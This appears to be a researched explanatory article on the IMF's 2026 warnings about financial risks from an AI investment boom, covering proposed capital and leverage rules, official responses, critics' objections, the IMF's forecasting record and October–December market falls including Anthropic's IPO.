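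A severe correction would probably hurt emerging markets, including India. In March 2020, foreign investors withdrew about $83 billion from emerging markets, according to the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group. Indian shares lost more than half their value between early 2000 and late 2001, although India had its own boom in software shares then and has no comparable AI boom now.

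The rebound is therefore good evidence that India can benefit when investors move gradually out of AI shares, but weak evidence that it would be safe if they rushed for cash. It is also a poor guide to other emerging markets, because Thailand and Malaysia depend more on the AI industry than India does, and many poorer countries have stock markets too small for large foreign funds to use.

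## What does the IMF want governments and regulators to do?

The IMF wants governments to reduce their debts and regulators to limit risky borrowing before a market correction. It reviews its members' economies and financial systems, advises them, and can attach conditions to its loans, but national authorities and the European Union set financial regulations. The United States, the centre of the AI boom, does not borrow from the IMF and can ignore its advice.

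Wu told Yicai that the IMF distinguishes between cleaning up after a crisis and building resilience beforehand, and advises governments to concentrate on resilience.

### Why a rescue would be harder now

The October GFSR found that monetary policy and government budgets can do less to protect financial stability than in much of the past two decades, according to *International Monetary Fund*, a page of research digests from the Spanish bank Santander.

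Higher yields make a rescue more expensive. In 2020, the US government could borrow for ten years at less than 1 percent. A rescue worth 5 percent of GDP, financed at 1 percent, adds 0.05 percent of GDP to yearly interest payments. At October's yield of 5.36 percent, the same rescue adds about 0.27 percent of GDP. The government also already owes more than it did in 2020.

Inflation limits how far central banks could respond to an AI bust. Bloomberg's *IMF chief urges action on rising fiscal risks* (2026) quoted Georgieva in August on the "tug of war" between the energy shock and demand from AI, both of which push prices up. A bust would remove only the pressure from AI, so a central bank might have to choose between supporting markets and fighting inflation caused by expensive oil.

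The IMF still wants authorities to have rescue tools ready. The Chinese summary of its April report, *全球金融稳定报告 概要* (2026), advises them to prepare for markets that stop working and to have emergency lending in place. At the IMF's April press briefing (2026), Adrian said central banks in several countries were already supporting markets in this way.

### Reducing public debt

The IMF wants credible plans to stop public debt from growing faster than the economy. A rough formula shows what that takes:

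yearly change in debt = primary deficit + (interest rate − growth) × debt

Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, has a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP and pays 4 percent interest, while its economy grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation. Its debt-to-GDP ratio rises by about 2 percentage points a year. If it cuts the deficit by half a point a year for four years, the ratio levels off at about 103 percent. Without the cuts, it would reach about 108 percent by then and keep rising.

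A plan to cut the deficit can help before the deficit falls much, because investors who believe it may accept a smaller term premium on new bonds straight away. They are more likely to believe a law that names the tax rises and spending cuts than a target set for a date after the next election.

Spending cuts also reduce demand, so a government that waited until an AI bust to start cutting would deepen the downturn, which is a good reason to pass the plan now and phase it in.

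Wu also wants many different investors to trade government bonds, so that the market does not depend on a few institutions. In April, the IMF recommended central clearing for repo loans. A clearing house stands between borrower and lender, so it can see how much each fund has borrowed through it and require the same security from every fund.

### More capital behind AI loans

Vamvakidis and Wu recommend sectoral capital requirements, which make banks hold more capital against one kind of lending. They would apply these to banks' exposures to AI, private credit and other nonbanks. The basic calculation is:

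required capital = loans × risk weight × 8%

A bank with $10 billion of AI loans at a risk weight of 100 percent has to fund $0.8 billion of them with its own capital. If the regulator raises the risk weight to 150 percent, the bank needs $1.2 billion of capital.

| How the bank lends | Risk weight | Capital needed for $10 billion | Lending that $0.8 billion supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to AI companies, before the change | 100% | $0.8 billion | $10 billion |
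| Directly to AI companies, after the change | 150% | $1.2 billion | $6.7 billion |
| To a fund that lends to AI companies | 20% | $0.16 billion | $50 billion |

The change has little effect on lending if the bank can find the extra $400 million. Suppose its shareholders expect a return of 12 percent a year and its other funding costs 5 percent. Replacing $400 million of that funding with capital costs an extra $28 million a year, so the bank has to charge AI borrowers about 0.28 percentage points more. In return, it can lose 12 percent of the loans instead of 8 percent before using up the capital behind them.

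A bank that cannot raise capital has to cut its AI lending by a third or move capital from other loans. The requirement therefore works best when banks are profitable, and could worsen a credit shortage if a regulator introduced it after a correction had started.

Banks could get around the rule by lending through private credit funds, as the last row of the table shows. A fund's own investors take the first losses, so some bank loans to these funds have a risk weight as low as 20 percent. In October 2025, Hedgeweek reported that lower capital requirements often made private credit loans more profitable for banks relative to the capital they used. Raising the risk weight only on direct AI loans would strengthen the incentive to lend through funds, so the IMF wants tougher requirements for both.

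Even then, the rule would not cover most data centre spending. In the Morgan Stanley estimate that IMF staff used in April, 55 percent of that spending through 2028 comes from hyperscalers' own cash and corporate bonds. A bank capital rule does not restrict hyperscalers from spending their profits or insurers from buying hyperscalers' bonds.

The IMF also recommends concentration limits. International rules already stop a bank from lending more than 25 percent of its core capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. But a bank with $100 billion of core capital could still lend $20 billion to each of five AI companies, for a total equal to all of its core capital. A limit on a bank's total lending to one industry would prevent this.

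Circular financing makes it harder to decide when several companies should count as one borrower. Under international rules, two companies can count as connected if one could not easily survive the other's failure, for example because the other provides at least half of its revenue. A neocloud with one dominant customer might meet that test. Applying the existing rule more strictly could therefore limit some of the risk without a new law on AI.

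### Less debt and faster access to cash outside banks

Nonbanks hold about half of the world's financial assets, according to the IMF, so rules for banks alone don't cover much of the financial system. Wu suggested restricting products such as single-stock leveraged ETFs and raising margin requirements.

In the earlier example, an investor put up half the price of some shares and received a margin call after a 29 percent fall. If the broker required 60 percent upfront, the margin call would come only after a 43 percent fall. With $100 of savings, the investor could buy $167 of shares instead of $200, so borrowing would also push prices up less. Regulators would have to set the higher requirement while markets were calm, because raising it in a crisis would force the sales they want to avoid.

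Some authorities already limit nonbank debt directly. Under a law that EU countries had to apply from April 2026, funds that make loans can generally have no more than $175 of exposure for each $100 of investors' money if investors can withdraw, and $300 if they cannot. Since 2024, Ireland's central bank has required certain funds that invest in British government bonds to be able to survive a 3-percentage-point rise in yields.

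Reducing liquidity mismatches means letting investors withdraw money only as fast as a fund can sell its assets. A private credit fund can require several months' notice. It can also make departing investors bear the loss from selling assets early to repay them. In the earlier example of a run, the fund got only 80 cents for each dollar of assets it sold early, so it could pay a departing investor $8 for a $10 stake. The remaining investors then lose nothing, and nobody gains by leaving first.

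The FSB and IOSCO, an association of securities regulators, have agreed recommendations on withdrawals, margin and leverage, according to a central banker's speech that BIS published. National authorities decide whether to adopt them.

### Better disclosure

The October report listed transparency among its top priorities, alongside resilience and preparedness, according to Xinhua. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also identified a lack of transparency, describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) raised a similar concern about circular deals.

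Useful disclosure would show how much of a supplier's revenue comes from companies it has invested in, which debts it has guaranteed, and what rent it has promised for data centres that are not yet open. Microsoft's statement that 45 percent of its contracted revenue came from OpenAI is a good example. Lenders also need to know how much a hedge fund owes other lenders. If Archegos's banks had known this, they could have demanded more collateral or lent less.

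Disclosure costs less than extra capital, and it doesn't require regulators to decide whether AI shares are overpriced. But it doesn't force anyone to borrow less, and investors in a boom may read the figures and buy anyway. Supervisors can intervene when data reveal a risk, which is why the IMF also asks them to share data across borders. It also proposes reporting and testing to prepare for cyberattacks.

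### What authorities have done

Authorities have issued many warnings but few new limits. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned in August of a possible disorderly correction. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reported that Canada's bank supervisor and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, also described AI as a threat to financial stability.

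The FSB has since shifted its concern from share prices to debt. At a meeting in Basel on 16–17 November, it warned that AI borrowers could struggle to repay if valuations or revenue fell short of expectations, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). Members also discussed asking for public comments on ways to measure leveraged trading in government bonds, and reviewed progress on their 2025 recommendations about nonbank leverage.

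None of this limits lending to AI companies. The 12 "sound practices" that the FSB published in October cover financial firms' use of AI. Its 2027 programme, due early that year, prioritises AI and nonbanks, but the FSB relies on its members to turn its recommendations into rules.

The Bank of England has combined strong warnings with lower capital demands. In December 2025, it cut its benchmark for banks' core capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, so the same capital can support almost 8 percent more lending. In November 2026, it said its completed capital review would support sustainable growth. It has also started a stress exercise on private equity and private credit, which could reveal losses that a test of banks alone would miss.

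The ECB has been more cautious about bank capital. In its November review, it stressed the need to keep banks resilient and called for nonbank rules that protect the whole market, not just each fund's investors. In December 2025, it had proposed merging some of the euro area's overlapping capital buffers without making banks less resilient.

US regulators have moved furthest towards looser rules. In November 2025, they relaxed a leverage rule that requires the largest banks to hold capital against all their assets, however safe. In December 2025, two of the three main bank regulators withdrew guidance that had discouraged banks from lending to companies with very high debts, typically more than six times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

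The looser leverage rule fits some of the IMF's aims, because it makes Treasuries cheaper for banks to hold, so they may buy more when others are selling. But withdrawing the lending guidance makes it easier for banks to finance heavily indebted companies, including some in AI. In April, the IMF had advised countries to finish adopting Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, and to avoid weakening their standards.

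As of early December 2026, none of these authorities appears to have introduced a capital requirement specifically for AI loans.

### The case against tighter rules

Critics say that tighter bank rules push lending to firms with less supervision. The American regulators made this argument when they withdrew their guidance. Good evidence supports it, but the shift is usually partial. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that when British regulators raised capital requirements for individual banks, branches of foreign banks, which those rules did not cover, made up for about a third of the lost lending.

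Moving some loans out of banks can even be an improvement. If a fund has no debt and its investors cannot withdraw early, those investors bear the losses instead of bank depositors. But if the fund borrowed the money from a bank, depositors are again at risk. A rule covering banks' loans to funds as well as to AI companies would address much of this objection.

Banks also object that capital rules slow useful investment. In July 2026, three Spanish banking associations proposed changes they said would let euro area banks lend over €2 trillion more, according to Santander. The 0.28-point increase in the earlier example would not stop a strong data centre project, and hyperscalers could avoid it by selling bonds. It would matter more to smaller developers, which have fewer ways to raise money. Regulators could reduce the harm by letting banks use the extra capital in a downturn, as Switzerland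 did in March 2020 when it suspended an extra requirement on mortgages.

The complaint that the rules would single out one industry is harder to answer. Regulators have long had special rules for property, but a mortgage is easy to recognise. An "AI loan" could be a loan to a chipmaker, a power company that supplies a data centre, or a software firm that uses AI in all its products. A narrow definition would be easy to avoid, while a broad one would penalise companies with little connection to the boom. The best approach would be to apply the rules when most of the money for repayment depends on AI customers, though banks would still argue about borderline cases.

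MFA, the hedge fund industry's lobby group, rejects the idea that hedge funds are a special danger. Its paper *Hedge funds are not a source of systemic risk* argues that mutual funds, pension funds and foreign governments sold the most Treasuries in March 2020, and that hedge funds often kept or increased their positions. But some hedge funds did sell, and hedge funds can make a crisis worse without being the largest sellers.

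Governments have their own reason to hesitate over tighter limits on hedge funds. In June 2026, the heads of the Canadian, German and Italian debt offices said hedge funds made bonds easier to trade, according to *Debt Chiefs Tout Benefits of Hedge Fund Growth in Bond Markets* (2026). Tighter limits could therefore raise yields somewhat, just as the IMF is asking governments to control their debts. However, the Bank of England's November report cited market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their leverage had contributed to the rise in French yields. Hedge funds may therefore lower governments' borrowing costs in calm markets but make them rise more sharply when governments can least afford it.

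## Is the warning overdone, and what have markets done since?

The warning does not look overdone, because IMF staff described how a fall in AI shares could do wider damage without saying that one was about to happen. AI shares have fallen sharply several times since mid-October 2026, but by early December none of the falls appeared to have caused a financial crisis.

### What US officials objected to

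US Treasury officials thought the IMF was too pessimistic, according to *IMF警告AI投资泡沫风险 呼吁全球合作稳增长* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. They pointed to record US share prices, strong output and an improving Japanese economy. They also expected US policies on tax, trade, energy and deregulation to bring more investment and lasting growth, and saw AI as a welcome boost to the economy.

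The article does not name the officials, but their colleague David Zervos, an adviser to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, complained publicly. Zervos, previously chief market strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told CNBC on 15 October that people should remember "how messy their forecasts have been", as quoted in International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back* (2026).

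Zervos was answering Georgieva's criticism of US debt, not the warning about AI. 中财网's *美国财长新顾问炮轰IMF* (2026) lists several past IMF errors that he cited. The IMF was optimistic about South-East Asia just before the 1997 crisis. In 2008, it forecast that the world economy would grow 3 percent in 2009, but the economy shrank. It was hopeful about Argentina after lending it a huge sum, but Argentina defaulted in 2020. In 2022, it was far too pessimistic about Russia.

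Although these four errors are a good reason to distrust the IMF's forecasts, they are weak evidence that it exaggerates danger, because in three of them it was too optimistic.

The dispute about debt matters because a jump in bond yields is one of the IMF's three risks. Bessent has said the United States can grow its way out of debt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *With U.S. debt above $40 trillion, the IMF chief warns*. That would take very strong growth. The US government owes investors roughly 100 percent of GDP, has a primary deficit of about 3 percent of GDP and pays about 3.5 percent interest on average. With those figures, the economy would have to grow by about 6.5 percent a year, including inflation, just to stop the debt ratio from rising.

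With inflation at 3 percent, that means real growth of about 3.5 percent. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to the Associated Press. AI would have to add the other 1.2 percentage points a year, more than twice what Georgieva hopes it will add to world growth. The gap would widen as the government replaced old bonds with new ones at yields above 5 percent.

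Washington's disagreement with the IMF was narrower than these comments suggest. The committee of ministers and central bankers that steers the IMF met in Bangkok on 17 October. According to *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (Lawder, 2026), the committee's chair said in a statement that economic risks were tilted to the downside and that "advanced intelligence technologies" were helping investment and trade but also carried risks.

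The committee's chair, Saudi finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan, said all members had agreed to the statement, although nearly half the delegates had walked out while Russia's finance minister was speaking (Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski, 2026, *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official*). Al-Jadaan praised the economy's "remarkable resilience" but saw "no room for complacency". The United States is a member, so it accepted that the risks were serious even though it objected to the IMF's tone and its advice on debt.

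### Do profits justify the prices?

Many investors dispute the warning on simpler grounds, arguing that the largest AI companies earn enough to justify their share prices. Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, argued in October 2025 that technology shares were not yet in a bubble. He calculated that the Magnificent 7 traded at about 27 times expected profits, roughly half the ratio for the seven largest companies in the late 1990s. He also pointed to the Magnificent 7's unusually strong balance sheets.

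The first part of that argument has held up better than the second. Profits have kept growing, but hyperscalers now spend most of their operating cash flow on investment and borrow much more than they did in 2025. Jason Wu told Yicai that it would be very worrying if debt became the main way of sustaining AI investment. He thought there was still too little hard evidence that AI would raise productivity and eventually pay for itself.

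Optimists can also point to Furman's estimate that an end to the boom would reduce US growth by only about half a percentage point in the first year. That is a reasonable estimate of the direct damage. But Furman used the Federal Reserve's model, which does not simulate a chain of failing funds and banks, so the estimate does not rule out the outcome that worries the IMF.

### Is the warning too mild?

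Gita Gopinath, the IMF's second-in-command until August 2025, has described much larger losses than those in the IMF's own scenarios. In an October 2025 article for *The Economist*, she estimated that a crash as severe as the dotcom one would cost US households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, and would lower US growth by about 2 percentage points.

A rough calculation supports Gopinath's estimate. If households cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar they lose, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $600 billion a year, or about 2 percent of US GDP. In the IMF's April scenario, US output is 1.5 percent lower after a 20 percent fall in share prices and several other shocks. Gopinath's result is worse mainly because she assumed prices would fall more than twice as far. She and the IMF's economists do not seem to disagree much about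 how a crash would affect spending.

Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told the BBC in October 2025 that if investors were pricing in a 10 percent chance of a serious market correction, he would put it closer to 30 percent. He expected it to come between six months and two years later, a period that ends in October 2027.

At a panel in Bangkok, Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 car that could leave the track and hit people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied, "I think it's worse than you describe", according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. Clark meant losing control of AI, not share prices. His comment is relevant to finance only because a frightening incident involving an advanced model is one of the triggers Georgieva listed.

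### The IMF's record

The October 2025 warning had mixed results. Before that month's meetings, Georgieva told finance officials, "Don't get too comfortable" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Behind the scenes of the IMF-World Bank Annual Meetings*, 2025).

| What the IMF expected or warned of in October 2025 | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| US shares were about 10 percent too expensive | They reached new records as profits grew, but chipmakers' shares fell sharply after June |
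| Government bond markets were under growing pressure | G7 yields rose by more than a percentage point, mostly because of oil |
| Hedge funds and other nonbanks could spread losses | One large AI investor, Situational Awareness, nearly failed, but another fund contained the damage |
| World economy would grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 | The forecast was still 3.1 percent |

An investor who sold US shares because of the warning would have missed large gains. The IMF was more accurate about bonds, although it did not foresee the war that caused most of the rise in yields. Its growth forecast deserves less credit than it seems to, because two surprises, the energy shock and the strength of AI investment, happened to offset each other.

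The IMF has given false alarms before. In June 2020, its staff warned that share prices did not reflect the weak economy and could fall again. A year later, the S&P 500 was almost 40 percent higher.

The IMF also missed the risks that led to the global financial crisis, the largest in recent decades. Its April 2006 Global Financial Stability Report said that banks had helped to make the financial system more resilient by passing credit risk on to many other investors. From 2007, losses on American mortgages spread through those same transfers of risk. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2011 that the Fund had given few clear warnings before the crisis.

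A false alarm like the one in 2020 is expensive for an investor but much less so for a bank supervisor. In the earlier example of a stricter capital rule, AI borrowers paid about 0.28 percentage points more in interest. Supervisors can therefore sensibly act on a warning that will probably turn out to be unnecessary, even if an investor would be wrong to sell everything in response.

### Why a quiet year proves little

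A warning about vulnerability is a claim about what would happen after a shock, so nobody can test it fully until one occurs. Even claims about the chance of a crisis are hard to test.

Suppose the IMF thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a financial crisis each year, and a critic puts it at 3 percent. (Both numbers are invented.) An observer who starts out undecided can update after each quiet year:

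chance that the IMF is right = 0.90^years / (0.90^years + 0.97^years)

| What happens | Chance that the IMF's figure is the right one |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% |
| One quiet year | 48% |
| Five quiet years | 41% |
| Ten quiet years | 32% |
| A crisis in the first year | 77% |

The quiet year after October 2025 is weak evidence against the warning. A crisis would be much stronger evidence for it, though not proof.

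The IMF's warnings are hard to prove wrong. It publishes a list of dangers every six months, so it will eventually be right about one of them, and it can explain any quiet period by saying that the shock has not come yet. Critics can reasonably ask for claims they can check.

One of the IMF's own measures can be tested against actual growth. In past GFSRs, IMF staff have estimated "growth-at-risk", a growth rate so low that they see only a 5 percent chance of a worse result. If the estimates are good, growth should fall below them about once in 20 years. But even with perfect estimates, there is a 36 percent chance that this never happens in a given 20 years, so the test needs decades of data.

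A quicker test is what happens when prices fall. IMF staff named things that could amplify a fall, including funds with large debts, crowded positions and leveraged ETFs. If AI shares dropped by a third but those funds sold little and lenders kept lending as usual, the staff would have overstated the danger. If a much smaller fall brought down funds and cut off credit, they would have understated it.

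### What central banks think

The main central banks broadly share the IMF's concerns, but they emphasise different parts of the problem.

| | Autumn 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | US shares were close to their most stretched since the dotcom boom | AI financing is complicated and hard to see into |
| European Central Bank | Fear of missing out may have pushed up share prices | Circular deals are a concern, and banks need to stay resilient |
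| US Federal Reserve | Shares were expensive relative to expected profits, and hedge funds had borrowed heavily | Large banks would withstand a severe recession |

The Bank of England and the ECB used to worry mainly about share prices but now worry more about how AI companies raise money. IMF staff made the same shift, as did the FSB in November. The shift makes sense because profits have partly caught up with share prices, while debt has grown quickly.

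In the Federal Reserve's 2026 bank stress test, which is not a judgement about AI, share prices roughly halve and all 32 banks still have enough capital. This is the best evidence that a fall in AI shares would not by itself bring down large American banks. It is much less reassuring about hedge funds and private lenders, which were not themselves tested.

These four similar warnings are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. The institutions' staff use much of the same data and meet regularly, and Andrew Bailey both runs the Bank of England and chairs the FSB.

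### The falls in Asia in mid-October

Markets tested the warning within days. The table lists the main falls in AI and Asian shares after the GFSR came out.

| When | What fell | Size of the fall | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 16 October | South Korean shares | Largest weekly fall in 18 years | US interest rates and doubts about AI spending |
| Week to 16 October | Japanese shares | 5.4% | The same |
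| 16 October | Indonesian shares | 11.6% in a day, the most in 28 years | The same |
| 22 October | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 6.7% in a day | Fears of an AI bubble |
| Within a week of 19 November | Anthropic's shares | More than 14% from the first day's close | Not clear |

The figures for the three Asian markets come from 中财网, which gives no percentage for South Korea. If October's fall there was the largest since 2008, it must have been bigger than the loss of about 13 percent in one week of March 2020.

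The suspected causes fit South Korea best because its stock market depends heavily on memory chips. An unexpectedly bad US inflation report that week made higher interest rates more likely, and investors were unsure how long the boom in AI orders would last.

They fit Indonesia less well, because it is better known for coal, palm oil and nickel than for chips. The 11.6 percent drop in a day probably had local causes too, and foreign investors may also have sold Indonesian shares to reduce their risk across emerging markets. The comparison with 28 years ago is striking because Indonesia was then in the Asian financial crisis. Its currency had collapsed and many of its banks were failing. Nothing similar appears to have happened in October.

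Japan's loss this week was bad, but it has had a much larger one recently. On 5 August 2024, the Nikkei index of Japanese shares fell 12.4 percent in one day, more than twice its loss for this whole week. It recovered most of that one-day loss the next day.

At least one of the IMF's amplifiers must have operated in South Korea, because leveraged ETFs have to sell after a fall unless new money comes in. If the market dropped by 2.75 percent on each of five days, a total fall of about 13 percent, funds with $10 billion in assets and twice the market's daily return would have to sell about $2.5 billion of exposure over the week. These sales would make the fall worse, but they would not by themselves stop banks from lending or companies from paying their bills.

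Yicai asked Wu whether such volatile markets had become a kind of casino. He said the swings in markets like South Korea's came mainly from concentration, and that the real gambling was investors' use of borrowed money. The steep falls that concentration causes hurt people other than shareholders only when debt is involved.

### Chip shares and French bonds

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was more than 26 percent below its late June high after the drop on 22 October. It had already fallen about 21 percent by the day before, with some of that decline coming in July, when Situational Awareness got into trouble.

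Chip shares were in a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20 percent. But if chipmakers made up 15 percent of a broad stock index and nothing else changed, a 26 percent fall in their shares would lower the index by only about 4 percent. The IMF's April scenario assumed a 20 percent fall in all US shares, so October was a much smaller test.

The near-failure of Situational Awareness remains the clearest case of forced selling, and it fits the IMF's account of leverage. Chip shares were even lower in October, yet no comparable fund appears to have collapsed. Funds may have reduced their debts after July, or the weakest ones may already have sold.

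The most worrying sign in October came from French government bonds, if the Bank of England's contacts are right that hedge funds helped push yields up by cutting their leverage. That would have amplified the stress in the market Wu considers most likely to start a crisis. But investors were worried about France's public finances, not AI, and Wu said trading in the main bond markets was still orderly.

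Technology shares fell in early November, after the US elections. On 6 November, Georgieva said market swings were making policymakers' work harder, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown*. She wanted central banks to consider that a weaker AI boom could slow growth while they were still fighting inflation. Raising interest rates too far just as AI investment drops could deepen the downturn.

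### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest IPO on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed the first day 17 percent higher, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

The price fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune. By 4 December, it was about 45 percent above the offer price, according to a later Fortune article.

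| | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| Close on 19 November | $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Low point in the first week | Below $83 | Below $1.5 trillion |
| 4 December | $120 | $2.2 trillion |

(The values other than $1.75 trillion assume that the number of shares did not change.)

Anthropic's value therefore fell by more than $250 billion and then rose by more than $650 billion in about two weeks. The swings were probably this large partly because only 980 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, were for sale, so a modest number of buyers and sellers set the price for all of it. Investors also have little evidence for judging what Anthropic is worth, because nearly all of its value depends on profits it has yet to make.

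The argument that profits justify AI share prices does not apply to Anthropic. At a price-earnings ratio of 25, a company worth $1.75 trillion needs yearly profits of $70 billion. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and the company was making an operating loss. At the 4 December share price, it would need $87 billion. Anthropic could earn that much if it keeps growing quickly, but its shareholders are paying for that growth in advance.

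For financial stability, the sale was mostly good news. Investors put $81 billion into an AI company four weeks after chip shares had plunged, when US government bonds were yielding more than 5 percent, which suggests that companies could still raise money. Equity is also safer than debt for a company in Anthropic's position.

Even if all of the money went to Anthropic, it would cover only about 9 percent of the company's spending commitments of about $895 billion. Most of the rest has to come from customers or further fundraising, and fundraising would be much harder if investors had turned against AI.

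The large swings in the share price also create a new way for losses to spread. Before November, a fall in Anthropic's value showed up only when the company raised money or its investors revised their accounts. Now anyone can see it every day, and brokers can accept the shares as security for margin loans. An investor who bought at $120 with half the money borrowed would get a margin call at about $86 if the broker required 30 percent equity. The shares had traded below that price less than two weeks earlier.
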